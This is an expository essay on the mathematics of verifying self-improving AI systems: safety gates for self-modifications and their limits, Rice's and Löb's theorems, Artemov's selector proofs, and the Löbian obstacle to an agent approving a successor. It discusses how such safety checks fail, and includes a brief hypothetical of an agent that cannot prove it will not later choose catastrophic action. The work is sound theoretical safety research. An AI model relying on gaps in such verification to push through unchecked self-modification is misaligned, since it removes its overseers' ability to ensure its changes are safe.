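### Gates that demand a proof

No gate can be both sound and complete for the true score, so an owner has to give something up. One option is to tolerate occasional mistakes, but they add up over many updates. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe from a few measured features, on which safe and unsafe changes can look alike. Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and let t_n be the probability that it accepts a safe one. The sum of the δ_n must be finite to limit the total risk over an endless run, while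 the sum of the t_n must be infinite for the gate to go on accepting safe changes indefinitely.

The two requirements conflict because, under Scrivens's assumptions, t_n is at most C·δ_n^β for constants C and β < 1. If δ_n falls as 1/n² and β is 3/4, then t_n is at most proportional to 1/n^1.5, so the sum of t_n is finite. The bound doesn't guarantee a finite sum for some risks that fall more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), but the gate still rejects most safe changes over any realistic period. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the owner allows a total risk of 1 over a million steps, the best such gate accepts only about 87 out of a million safe changes.

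The other option is to give up completeness. Scrivens describes a gate that accepts a change to a model's parameters only if the change is small enough for a mathematical bound to rule out harm. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this gate accepted about 35 per cent of safe changes and no unsafe ones. For the largest set of parameters, though, the guarantee depended on estimated bounds. The gate also rejects any change too large for its bound, even a safe one.

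A more general gate accepts q only if the proposal comes with a proof, in a sound theory T, that J(q) > J(p). Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the best-known design of this kind. Such a gate always halts because checking a proof is mechanical, and it accepts only real improvements because T is sound. But it must also reject some real improvements.

The check misses the following improvement. Let p be a program that searches for a contradiction in T and outputs 1 if it finds one, and let q be the program "Output 1". Since T is sound, it contains no contradiction, so p runs forever and scores 0, and q is a strict improvement. But a proof in T that q is a strict improvement would yield a proof in T that T is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

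Moser and colleagues show with a more general argument that the gate misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list all the *provable* improvements by going through every finite string in order, checking whether it is a proof in T that some q improves on some p, and printing the pair if so. No program can list all the *true* improvements. If one could, we could find J(p) for any program p by running p on input 0 while watching the list for the entry "'Output 1' improves on p". The run eventually outputs 1 if J(p) = 1, and the entry eventually appears if J(p) = 0, so this procedure would always find J(p), which Rice's theorem rules out.

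Infinitely many true improvements are therefore missing from the list of provable ones. If only finitely many were missing, a programmer could add them by hand and get a complete list, which is impossible.

With this simple score, the gate misses an improvement only when T can't prove that the current program p fails, because if J(q) = 1, a record of q's run is enough to prove it. With a more demanding score, the gate also misses some improvements because T can't prove that the candidate succeeds. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it doubles every number, and the current program triples instead. The doubling program that first follows a Goodstein sequence would be a real improvement, but a gate that requires proofs in Peano arithmetic would never accept it.

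### Programs that designers understand

Engineers write reliable programs every day in spite of Rice's theorem. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge makes this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply to Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, who had argued from the theorem that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system. CSER answers that the theorem concerns procedures that must work for *arbitrary* programs, while engineers study particular ones and can write them to be easy to verify. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

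This is correct, as the induction proof for "Output n + n" in the first section illustrates. But a designer who uses only programs with such proofs has a gate that requires proofs, and so has given up completeness. This matters little when people write the candidates and can choose a different one if a proof fails. It may matter more when a self-improving system generates the candidates, since the best ones may be hard for anyone to understand. CSER replies that designers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The disagreement is then about how much a system can improve within such limits, which Rice's theorem doesn't settle.

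Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is much more pessimistic, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This doesn't follow from the paper's argument, which concerns a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Rice's theorem does imply that no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its status as safe or unsafe.

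For a counterexample, suppose a program is safe if it halts on every input and outputs only even numbers. Let each new version add 2 to the output of the old one, except that if the old version outputs 0 on input 0, the new version always outputs 1. This rule turns the safe program "Output 0" into an unsafe one, so the theorem applies. But if the first program is "Output 2", its successors output 4, 6, 8 and so on. Their behaviour changes each time, yet we can prove by induction that they are all safe.

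### Restricted designs

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building systems from parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. It also calls for every system to be guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network meets this condition because it performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size. In principle, someone could check its output on every possible input, but a 40-character input takes up 320 bits, which gives more than 10^96 possibilities, too many to check.

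Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method for cases in which a program can check each output. The system runs this checker on every output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any model that always halts, though the defaults may make it less useful, and someone still has to write the checker. Putting the model inside a loop, as AI agents do, can remove the guarantee because the loop may never end. They would restore it by limiting the total number of steps.

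Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking even one finite system can require an infeasible amount of computation, and that no algorithm can check a property across finite systems of every size. The first objection is serious. The second matters less if the system has a fixed amount of memory, because it then has only finitely many possible successors.

A restricted programming language can also guarantee halting. Suppose the number of times each loop repeats must be set before it starts, as in the doubling program. A gate can then find J(q) by running q. The candidate q can't defeat the gate by running it, because no program written in such a language can run every program in that language. If one could, adding 1 to its output would give the contradiction from the first section, and since every program halts, the contradiction would be unavoidable. But goals that cover infinitely many inputs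 remain difficult. The candidate that doubles every number only if Goldbach's conjecture is true can be written in this language too.

### Judgement from outside the loop

The theorems about gates don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because it isn't fully automatic. Moser and colleagues treat this as a reason to base some decisions on human judgement. But the person can still be wrong, and nobody yet knows how to judge the Goldbach candidate.

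Panigrahy and Sharan describe one case where an outsider does have an advantage. Let A be a checker that may answer "don't know" but is never wrong when it reports that a program halts on every input. They construct a program G that takes two inputs, a program P and a record of a run of A. If the record is genuine and ends with A reporting that P halts on every input, G runs P on the same two inputs and then outputs something different from P's result. Otherwise, G stops at once.

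If A is never wrong, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly declared that P halts. But A can never declare this about G. If it did, someone could give G its own text and the record of that declaration. G would then run itself on those same inputs and output something different from its own output, which is impossible. So anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that G always halts, while A can only output "don't know". Adding G to the list of programs that A accepts produces a new checker, which has its own G.

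The advantage comes from assuming that A is never wrong, not from being human. A second program that made the same assumption could give the same proof. If A does make mistakes, the proof fails.

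## Why a theory cannot vouch for all its own proofs

Anyone who assumes that the checker A is never wrong can prove that G halts, although A can't report it. An agent that reasons in a theory T would gain a similar advantage from knowing that T never proves anything false. Each instance of that knowledge, "if □φ, then φ", is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, so the agent might hope to prove it in T. In 1955, Martin Löb showed when this is possible. With an arrow for "if … then", Löb's theorem is:

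> If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves "if ψ, then φ" for any formula ψ. So T proves "if □φ, then φ" for exactly those formulas φ that it already proves, and the agent doesn't need the implication for those formulas.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb's theorem answered a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H equivalent to its own *provability*. The answer isn't obvious, since H could consistently be either true and provable or false and unprovable. But T proves □H → H because of how H is built, so by Löb's theorem T proves H.

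### Three properties of □

Löb's proof depends on three properties of the provability statement:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof is a finite object, and T is strong enough to carry out the computation that checks it.
2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Anyone with a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can join them and add one line to get a proof of ψ.
3. T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first property again, this time as a theorem of T.

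None of the three allows a step from □φ to φ.

### A sentence about its own provability

The proof also needs a sentence L that is equivalent in T to □L → φ, or "if L is provable, then φ". L can't contain a complete copy of itself, for the same reason that a program can't. The solution is the one used in the quine. Let B(x) be this formula:

> If T proves the sentence obtained by putting the number x into formula number x, then φ.

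Like every formula, B(x) has a code number. Call it b, and put b into B(x). The result is L:

> If T proves the sentence obtained by putting the number b into formula number b, then φ.

B(x) is formula number b, and substituting b for x gives L, so L is about its own provability. The number b both identifies the formula and is inserted into it, just as the string s in the Python quine is both the template and the value inserted into it.

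*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives the recursion theorem, self-reproducing machines and a paradox named after Löb from a single diagonal scheme. The paradox appears to prove any sentence. Suppose the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true. Then 2 + 2 = 5 follows. This shows that if the sentence is true, 2 + 2 = 5, which is what the sentence means. The sentence is therefore true, and so 2 + 2 = 5.

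Replacing "true" with "provable in T" blocks the argument, because T can't in general derive φ from "φ is provable". But if T proves □φ → φ for a particular φ, the argument works for that φ.

### The proof, line by line

Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | This is one half of the equivalence between L and □L → φ. |
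| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | T proves line 1, so by property 1 it proves that line 1 is provable. |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | By property 2, a proof of L would give a proof of □L → φ. |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | By property 2 again, adding a proof of □L would give a proof of φ. |
| 5 | □L → □□L | By property 3, if L is provable, then so is □L. |
| 6 | □L → □φ | From lines 4 and 5, if L is provable, then φ is provable. |
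| 7 | □φ → φ | This is the assumption. |
| 8 | □L → φ | From lines 6 and 7, if L is provable, then φ. |
| 9 | L | Line 8 is equivalent to L. |
| 10 | □L | T proves line 9, so by property 1 it proves that L is provable. |
| 11 | φ | This follows from lines 8 and 10. |

Without line 7, the argument stops at line 6, which shows only that a proof of L would lead to a proof of φ.

The recursion theorem, which lets programs copy themselves, has the same form as Löb's theorem. Let □A stand for the text of a program that produces a result of type A. *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom* (2017) then gives the recursion theorem the type □(□A → A) → □A. This means that if a program produces a result when given a suitable source text, we can write another that supplies its own text and produces the result unaided. In logic, where □A means that T proves A, the same formula is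 Löb's theorem stated inside T. A program can safely use this kind of self-reference to print its own text. But if T proves that φ holds whenever T proves φ, then T also proves φ, whether or not φ is true.

### Consistency and the soundness schema

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is 0 = 1. Since T proves that 0 and 1 are different, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that T is consistent. If T proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1. So a theory of this strength that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

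A consistent T therefore can't prove its whole soundness schema, because the schema includes "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1". T also can't prove the schema's instance for any other formula that it doesn't prove, including formulas that it refutes. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that 7 is not even, but it can't prove "if Peano arithmetic proves that 7 is even, then 7 is even", because it would then prove its own consistency.

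An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its whole soundness schema, so even if T proved its own schema, that alone would be no reason to trust T. Adding the schema to T as new axioms gives a stronger theory that proves T sound. But the stronger theory has its own soundness schema, which it can't prove if it is consistent.

Redefining provability can avoid the theorem, but it weakens what a consistency proof shows. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives a simple example, in which a formula counts as provable if T proves it *and* it is not 0 = 1. T can then prove immediately that 0 = 1 is not "provable". But this notion lacks the second property. If T were inconsistent, 0 = 0 and 0 = 0 → 0 = 1 would both count as provable, while 0 = 1 still would not. T's proof that 0 = 1 is not "provable" therefore doesn't rule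 out a contradiction in T.

### Accepting one proof and accepting all proofs

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from using proofs. Write p:φ for "the number p codes a proof of φ". For any particular p and φ, T proves

> p:φ → φ

If p codes a proof of φ, then T proves φ and therefore this conditional. If p doesn't, T can establish that by computation, and the conditional holds because its first part is false. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls this principle explicit reflection and traces it to a 1938 lecture by Gödel.

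The statement □φ means that *some* number codes a proof of φ. For each number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". But T doesn't prove "if some number codes a proof of φ, then φ" unless it proves φ itself.

An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can check the steps of the induction proof that the doubling loop agrees with "Output n + n". It can then accept the rewrite without judging any other proof.

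General trust would matter, for example, with the candidate that doubles every number only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The agent might want a policy of installing it after learning from a reliable source that Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture, without seeing the proof. To justify this policy, the agent would have to prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true". By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves this statement only if it proves the conjecture. The agent can accept a proof when someone produces it, but can't establish beforehand that the existence of a proof would be enough to justify installing the candidate.

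Peano arithmetic can prove some statements for each number separately but not for all numbers at once, because its axioms also hold in larger structures, called nonstandard models, which have extra elements after all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then in some of these models an extra element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it corresponds to no actual finite proof. A theorem must hold in every structure that satisfies the axioms, so Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such element exists.

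### Artemov's selector proofs

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, thinks this gap undermines the usual reading of Gödel's theorem. Let C(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The usual consistency formula, "C(x) for all x", also covers the extra elements of nonstandard models. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov argues that David Hilbert, the mathematician who first called for consistency proofs, was concerned only with actual finite derivations. On this view, consistency is the schema C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. Peano arithmetic can't prove the single formula, but it may still be able to prove the schema.

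If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it proves each C(n) separately by checking n. Artemov agrees that this isn't enough, because these separate proofs don't show that the checks will always succeed. A *selector proof* therefore has two parts. The selector is a computable function s that takes n and returns a proof of C(n). The verifier is a single proof, in Peano arithmetic, that s(x) is a proof of C(x) for every x.

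Given a derivation D, Artemov's selector constructs its proof as follows:

1. It finds a limit on the complexity of the formulas in D. There is one, because D is finite.
2. It writes down a definition of truth for formulas up to that limit. Peano arithmetic has such a definition for each limit, but none that covers all formulas.
3. It proves that every formula in D is true by this definition and that 0 = 1 is not.
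4. It concludes that 0 = 1 does not occur in D.

The whole procedure is mechanical, and Peano arithmetic proves that it works for every D.

Artemov points out that mathematicians already prove schemas in this way. Complete induction, for example, lets us assume a result for all numbers smaller than x when proving it for x. Textbooks justify it with a recipe that derives each instance from ordinary induction, and nobody concludes that complete induction is unprovable in Peano arithmetic.

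The selector must use more and more of the induction axioms as the formulas in D become more complex. For any finite set of its own axioms, Peano arithmetic can prove the soundness schema "if φ follows from those axioms, then φ". If one finite set were enough for all the selector's proofs, Peano arithmetic could therefore prove "C(x) for all x", which Gödel's theorem rules out. Artemov concludes that the theorem excludes only consistency proofs confined to a finite part of Peano arithmetic.

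### The reply, and the trust that is still missing

The standard reply is that the verifier proves only that every C(x) is *provable*. Getting from there to "C(x) for all x" requires assuming that what Peano arithmetic proves is true, which is the assumption in question. Artemov answers, correctly, that explicit reflection leads from the proof s(n) to C(n) for any particular n, but this works for only one number at a time.

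Richard Kimberly Heck, a philosopher at Brown University, made a related objection in 2019. Even a weak theory can prove that every C(n) is provable in T, even when T is inconsistent, because a computation proves C(n) if n doesn't code a contradiction, and if n does, T proves everything, including C(n). In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), Artemov called this a misunderstanding of the proposal, but Heck maintained in the same discussion that Artemov's proof was an informal version of the same weak claim. The 2024 paper rejects a selector that works by these two cases as a "fake", because a genuine selector has to come from an argument that D contains no contradiction. Artemov accepts that telling genuine selectors from fake ones can take informal judgement, but replies that logicians also need such judgement to decide that the usual formula expresses consistency.

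Artemov extends the truth-definition method to every theory that contains Peano arithmetic. The construction never uses the theory's consistency, so it works even for Peano arithmetic with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. Given the one-line derivation of 0 = 1 in that theory, the selector returns a proof, in the same theory, that the derivation doesn't contain 0 = 1. The informal argument fails in this case because an axiom is false, so any reassurance comes from believing the axioms. Artemov concedes that the proof's value depends on how much one already trusts T.

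A theorem in Gadsby (2025), *Properties of Selector Proofs*, gives the exact limit. If F(x) is a property that a computation can check for each x, T has a selector proof of F exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then F(x) for all x". When F expresses consistency, T only has to prove "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". Gadsby does not take a position on whether Artemov's schema is the right way to express consistency, and the theorem also applies to the selectors that Artemov calls fake.

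The doubling program that first follows a Goodstein sequence returns 2n only if the sequence terminates. Gadsby lists the termination of these sequences among the facts with selector proofs, so Peano arithmetic proves that, for every n, it can prove that the program returns 2n. Someone who trusts Peano arithmetic in general can conclude that the program does return 2n for every n, but an agent limited to Peano arithmetic's theorems can't.

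Artemov's 2026 paper presents the result as removing a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. The result may help a system certify derivations it already has. But as Grobner notes, selector proofs provide no general way to infer truth from provability. An agent deciding whether to build a successor needs to make that inference, because the successor's derivations don't exist yet and so can't be given to the selector.

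## The Löbian obstacle to trusting an equal successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) announced a draft paper that models an agent's decision whether to build a successor. He had done the research with Marcello Herreshoff and refined it at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wanted to describe agents that *tile*, which means that each agent approves successors with the same design and goals as its own, and these approve further successors in turn, so the design repeats like tiles. The most straightforward agent of this kind runs into a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle.

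### Two registers and a successor

In one example, an agent can write a whole number in each of two registers, or memory cells. It earns $20 if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, gets nothing if it leaves the registers alone, and loses $1,000 if it writes anything else. The right numbers are 2 and 6, in either order.

With these payments, a guess is worthwhile only if the agent is more than about 98 per cent sure of it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents follow a stricter rule and act only after proving in T that the action will either achieve the goal or leave everything undisturbed. The second condition lets an agent take an action that may have no effect.

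Suppose that this agent, the parent, considers building a successor and leaving the registers to it. Let R(m, n) stand for "m + n = 8 and m × n = 12". The successor searches for proofs in T, and it writes m and n only if it finds a proof of R(m, n). Before building it, the parent has to prove in T that the successor will either fill the registers correctly or leave them alone. The natural proof goes like this:

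| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the successor writes nothing, the registers stay as they are. | The parent reads this off the successor's code. |
| 2 | For all m and n, if the successor writes m and n, then □R(m, n). | In the code, the writing routine runs only after a proof checker has accepted a proof of R(m, n). |
| 3 | For all m and n, if □R(m, n), then R(m, n). | Whatever the successor proves is true. |
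| 4 | For all m and n, if the successor writes m and n, then R(m, n). | This follows from steps 2 and 3. |
| 5 | The successor fills the registers correctly or leaves them alone. | This follows from steps 1 and 4. |

T proves steps 1 and 2, because they only describe what a particular piece of code does. Steps 4 and 5 are ordinary logic. But if T is consistent, it can't prove step 3, which covers every pair of numbers and so implies "if □R(3, 5), then R(3, 5)". R(3, 5) is false, since 3 × 5 is 15, so by Löb's theorem a consistent T can't prove that implication.

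The parent finds nothing wrong with the successor's code, goal or rule for acting. It can show that the successor would write 3 and 5 only after finding a proof that 3 × 5 = 12, but it can't show in T that no such proof exists.

In this task, the successor could avoid the obstacle by adding and multiplying the two numbers itself instead of looking for a proof about them. Step 2 would then be that the calculation had given 8 and 12, from which T can derive R(m, n) without mentioning provability. The obstacle matters for goals that no calculation can check. If the successor's job is to replace a doubling routine with a faster one that doubles *every* number, it can't try all the inputs, so it has to rely on a proof, and the parent has to rely on the successor's proofs.

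### The same problem with an exact copy

The successor can be an exact copy of the parent, which the parent can print at once, as the quine shows. Steps 1 and 2 are then about the parent's own rule. But the copy also reasons in T, so step 3 is unchanged and T still doesn't prove it. The parent therefore can't approve a copy of itself by this route.

Once the parent has proved R(2, 6), it will write 2 and 6 in the registers itself, since it needs no assumptions about other proofs in T. But it won't build a copy to do the same job under the same rule. Its designers can see that the copy is safe because they believe T is sound. Otherwise they would have given the agent a different theory.

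The difficulty arises even for an agent that never builds a successor. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai pointed out that an agent that stays switched on has to trust its own later decisions. If it will have the power to blow up the Earth tomorrow, it can't prove today that it won't then find a proof that doing so is best. It can prove that shutting down now is harmless, but it can't prove the same of staying on. Dai concluded that the problem lies in making decisions purely on proofs and has little to do with self-modification. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the problem at the MIRI workshops, gave a similar example of an agent that is offered 10 dollars to kill itself. If the agent can't prove that its future decisions will be good, it can't prove that it should refuse.

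### Why the parent can't simply predict the successor

T may still prove that the successor is safe in some other way. In the register example, the parent could run the successor's search in advance. If the search ends with a proof of R(2, 6), the parent can verify that the successor will write 2 and 6 and that those numbers are right. This takes only a finite run, so the parent doesn't need step 3.

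But by then the parent has done all the successor's work. Suppose the task were to fill the registers with two factors of a 600-digit number, and the parent could not find them. A successor with a better method would be valuable because the parent could not predict what it would write. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made this a requirement, which they called the Vingean principle after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had argued that an author can't predict what a smarter character would do. Under this principle, the parent may reason about its successor's actions only in general. It can prove that *every* action the successor takes will have a proof behind it, as in step 2, but its argument must not depend on knowing which actions those will be.

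The principle matters even more in a long chain. A parent that had to foresee every action would also need to foresee those of its successor's successors, including designs that nobody has thought of yet. A general argument avoids this: if each agent builds only safe successors, the first agent can conclude that the millionth is safe without understanding its design. That argument needs step 3 for every generation.

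### A weaker theory for each successor

One way to get step 3 is to give the parent a stronger theory than the successor's. Let T+1 be T plus, for each formula φ(x), the axiom that for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. These axioms are slightly stronger than the soundness schema, which covers one statement at a time. The extra strength is needed because step 3 has to cover all the successor's possible actions at once. A parent that reasons in T+1 can prove step 3 for a successor that reasons in T, and so can approve that successor.

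The successor now has the parent's old problem. It reasons in T, so it can't approve a successor that also reasons in T. To allow one more generation, the designers can start with T+2, which adds the same kind of axioms about T+1. The parent then reasons in T+2, its successor in T+1 and the next one in T. Starting from T+100 gives a hundred generations of successors. The last of them could still approve a successor with a theory weaker than T, since Peano arithmetic, for example, can prove the soundness of any finite set of its own axioms, but the theories would keep getting weaker.

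Starting with an infinite supply of axioms doesn't prevent this. Let T+ω contain the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. A parent that reasons in T+ω can approve a successor that uses T+1,000,000,000, but not one that also uses T+ω. It has to choose some finite number, and each later successor must have a smaller one. Designers could start higher, with T+ω+1 or beyond, but the chain would still end. The labels are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

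Alternating between two theories, neither stronger than the other, doesn't avoid the decline. A theory can prove another consistent without being stronger than it, as Qiaochu Yuan, another commenter on the post, pointed out in correcting a footnote in the draft. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, had proved Peano arithmetic consistent in a theory that is neither stronger nor weaker. But the parent needs its successor's theory to be sound, and consistency isn't enough for that. Suppose the parent's theory A proves "if B proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Whenever B proves some φ, A can check that proof, so A proves φ as well. A therefore proves everything B proves. It also proves that B is consistent, which B can't prove if it is consistent. So A is strictly stronger than B, and B can't trust A in the same way.

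The weaker theories lose useful mathematics. If T is Peano arithmetic, T+1 can infer that all Goodstein sequences reach 0 from the existence of a proof for each one, but T alone can't prove this general statement. A parent that reasons in T+1 could accept the doubling program that first follows a Goodstein sequence, but the successor it approves would have to reject the same program because it couldn't prove the program safe. Nobody would want that program, but it illustrates how each generation can justify fewer rewrites than the one before, even though successors were meant to improve on their parents.

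### Is proof too high a standard?

The register task itself doesn't require proof, since 98 per cent confidence is enough to make an attempt worthwhile. Muehlhauser (2013) raised a similar objection with Fallenstein, a researcher at Bristol University, in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. Fallenstein agreed that no realistic AI would prove that its actions lead to good outcomes, and called the proof-based agent a "toy model". The argument for such a high standard is that a system may rewrite itself many times.

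At 98 per cent confidence per step, a chain of 100 successors would have only about a 13 per cent chance of avoiding any error. Fallenstein had billions of rewrites in mind. Keeping the risk of each rewrite below one in 100 billion is enough to give a 99 per cent chance that a billion of them all go well. Testing can't establish that the risk is that low, especially for an early rewrite whose most important effects will come much later, when the system is far more powerful and its circumstances are completely different.

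Yudkowsky argued that proofs can keep the risk of failure from growing with each rewrite. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, a chain of 1,000 rewrites fails about 63 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that each rewrite comes with a proof from the same axioms, and that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that one of the axioms is false. True axioms yield only true theorems, so the risk from the axioms stays at one in a thousand however many proofs the agents produce. Yudkowsky limited this argument to changes inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. Even there, hardware can fail. Fallenstein suggested proving what a program would do on an ideal computer, then using error correction to make a real one behave almost the same way.

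The total risk also stays limited if the risk of each rewrite shrinks fast enough, as in Scrivens's analysis of gates. One commenter gave the example of a 1 per cent risk, then 0.1 per cent, then 0.01 per cent and so on. Anyone relying on this would have to explain why each rewrite should be so much safer than the last.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, proposed a more flexible tool from statistics, the martingale. In the version the commenters worked out, the system has a score between 0 and 1, where 0 means a permanent catastrophe, and no rewrite may lower the *expected* score. If the score is 0.99 today, its expected value at any later time is at least 0.99. Because the score is never more than 1, its expected value can't be greater than the probability that it is above 0. So the probability of avoiding catastrophe is at least 99 per cent, however long the chain.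 Individual rewrites can carry some risk if possible gains balance it.

Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that this allows slightly larger risks on some steps but still requires extreme confidence on most of them. Steinhardt thought restating the problem was useful in itself because it suggests new approaches, such as accepting a risk only when the system expects to learn something that will reduce later risks. The method shows that guarantees other than proof could also last. But somebody still has to establish that a rewrite won't lower the expected score, and if the new version will choose later rewrites, that includes judging how well it will choose them.

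Löb's theorem is about proof, and Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Fallenstein had expected such agents to have trouble too, because Löb's theorem belongs to a family of diagonal arguments, along with Turing's on the halting problem, and similar arguments defeat simple ways of assigning probabilities. These positions are compatible, because Armstrong removed one reason for thinking that a probabilistic agent can't trust its equal but did not show that it can. Christiano made much the same point in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, saying that probabilities soften the impossibility proofs but that proofs of what is possible were still missing.

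Muehlhauser also doubted that proofs about a whole AI system would ever be practical, given how much computation and human labour formal verification takes. Fallenstein expected future AI systems to be better at verification than people, and to prove things about all their own parts while using other methods for the outside world. They might prove only modest facts about some parts, for example that an image-processing routine always finishes within a certain time. Fallenstein would insist on proof for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals, because a mistake there might be impossible to correct.

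### How people manage

People plan for their future selves without proving that their future reasoning will be sound. Nick Beckstead argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that evolution had produced agents who aren't stopped by this obstacle, so the ordinary development of AI would probably produce them too. He asked for a realistic case in which a machine would fail because nobody had done this research.

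Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that people change themselves very little. Someone may give up environmentalism, but the design of their brain stays the same, and even the difference between a human and a chimpanzee is small compared with the changes a self-improving AI might make to itself. Muehlhauser gave the example of his own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which left his brain's basic learning mechanisms unchanged. He added that people's goals change quite often. Fallenstein thought that a person who attempted a long series of deep changes using careful but ordinary reasoning would most likely end up with different values.

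People can reason usefully about their own futures without step 3, but nobody has tested whether such reasoning is reliable enough for a billion fundamental rewrites. The comparison with people is more encouraging if an AI system needs only a few large changes, or if most changes leave its goals and basic reasoning alone.

Christiano gave Beckstead a different answer, noting that people also reasoned well before anyone had formalised logic, and that this would have been a poor argument against formalising it. Existing formal theories of reasoning don't explain how an agent can justifiably rely on its own reasoning. He thought such an explanation would help people predict what powerful systems will do, even if engineers could build them without it. Beckstead replied that he was claiming only that whoever builds advanced AI would either never need the answer or find it along the way, not that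 the research was worthless. Their disagreement is about how AI research will go, which Löb's theorem can't settle.

### A separate proof for every change

Some critics in 2013 suggested a simpler approach, in which every proposed change must come with a proof that it is safe. This would rule out some safe changes, which they considered a minor loss. A self-modifying system could stick to changes that are easy to analyse, for example by dividing a program's possible states into a finite number of groups and checking which groups can lead to which.

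Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent already follows this rule, since it builds nothing without a proof. The table above shows the proof it would ideally use. If it has to rely on that proof, however, it rejects every successor that relies on proofs as strong as its own. This is a more serious problem than undecidability, which would only make the parent miss an occasional improvement, and that would be tolerable.

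Conventional program analysis works well when the code under review largely settles what the program will do. It is much less useful when the program will design another program, which will design another. Proving the first change safe then requires showing that the successor will reason correctly about its own successor, and that relies on step 3. The critics rely on step 3 too. They consider their rule safe because they believe that a change with a proof of safety really is safe. The agent can't draw that conclusion about a successor that follows the same rule in the same theory, even though the critics can draw it about the agent.

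The suggestion works better for limited changes. Suppose the parent wants to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, and can prove that both always return the same list. If it only has to prove that the new version will do at least as well as the present one, it may be able to approve the change without trusting any future proofs, because both versions would go on to make the same decisions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent needs more, because it must prove that the new version will achieve the goal or do no harm. The Gödel machine instead compares the new version with the present one. But this comparison is easy only when the two behave alike, and a successor that reasons better than its parent will sometimes decide differently.

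### What its authors claimed for it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that the difficulty would block AI. In his post, Yudkowsky described the paper's content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" and defended the work by comparing it to chess. Knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is far from being able to build Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But someone who couldn't describe a perfect player even with unlimited power would be confused about chess itself, and would have no hope of building a practical player. Yudkowsky thought self-modification was probably similar, but said he couldn't be certain.

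Jonah Sinick debated this with Yudkowsky at length and was not convinced. He thought there were so many possible designs for advanced AI, perhaps 10 billion, that research on any one of them was very unlikely to be useful. He expected the first general AI to consist of many interacting specialised modules, as he believed the human mind does, and wanted to wait until its design was clearer. Yudkowsky replied that ideas in computer science carry over from one design to another, and that Sinick's argument would have ruled out most AI research of the previous 60 years.

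Yudkowsky's reply is a persuasive defence of theoretical research in general, but it leaves open how widely this result applies. The argument in the table applies to any agent that acts only on proofs in one fixed theory and wants to approve an equal without predicting its actions. It doesn't cover agents that rely on tests or probabilities. Those agents still have to decide how far to trust the judgement of a successor whose choices they can't foresee, but Löb's theorem doesn't establish whether they can.

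## Ways to let an agent trust an equal successor

The parent in the register example needed to prove that whatever its successor proves is true, and a consistent theory T can't prove this about itself. Researchers have tried to repair the argument by giving the two agents different theories, limiting what the parent has to trust, replacing "true" with a weaker notion, or replacing proof with probability.

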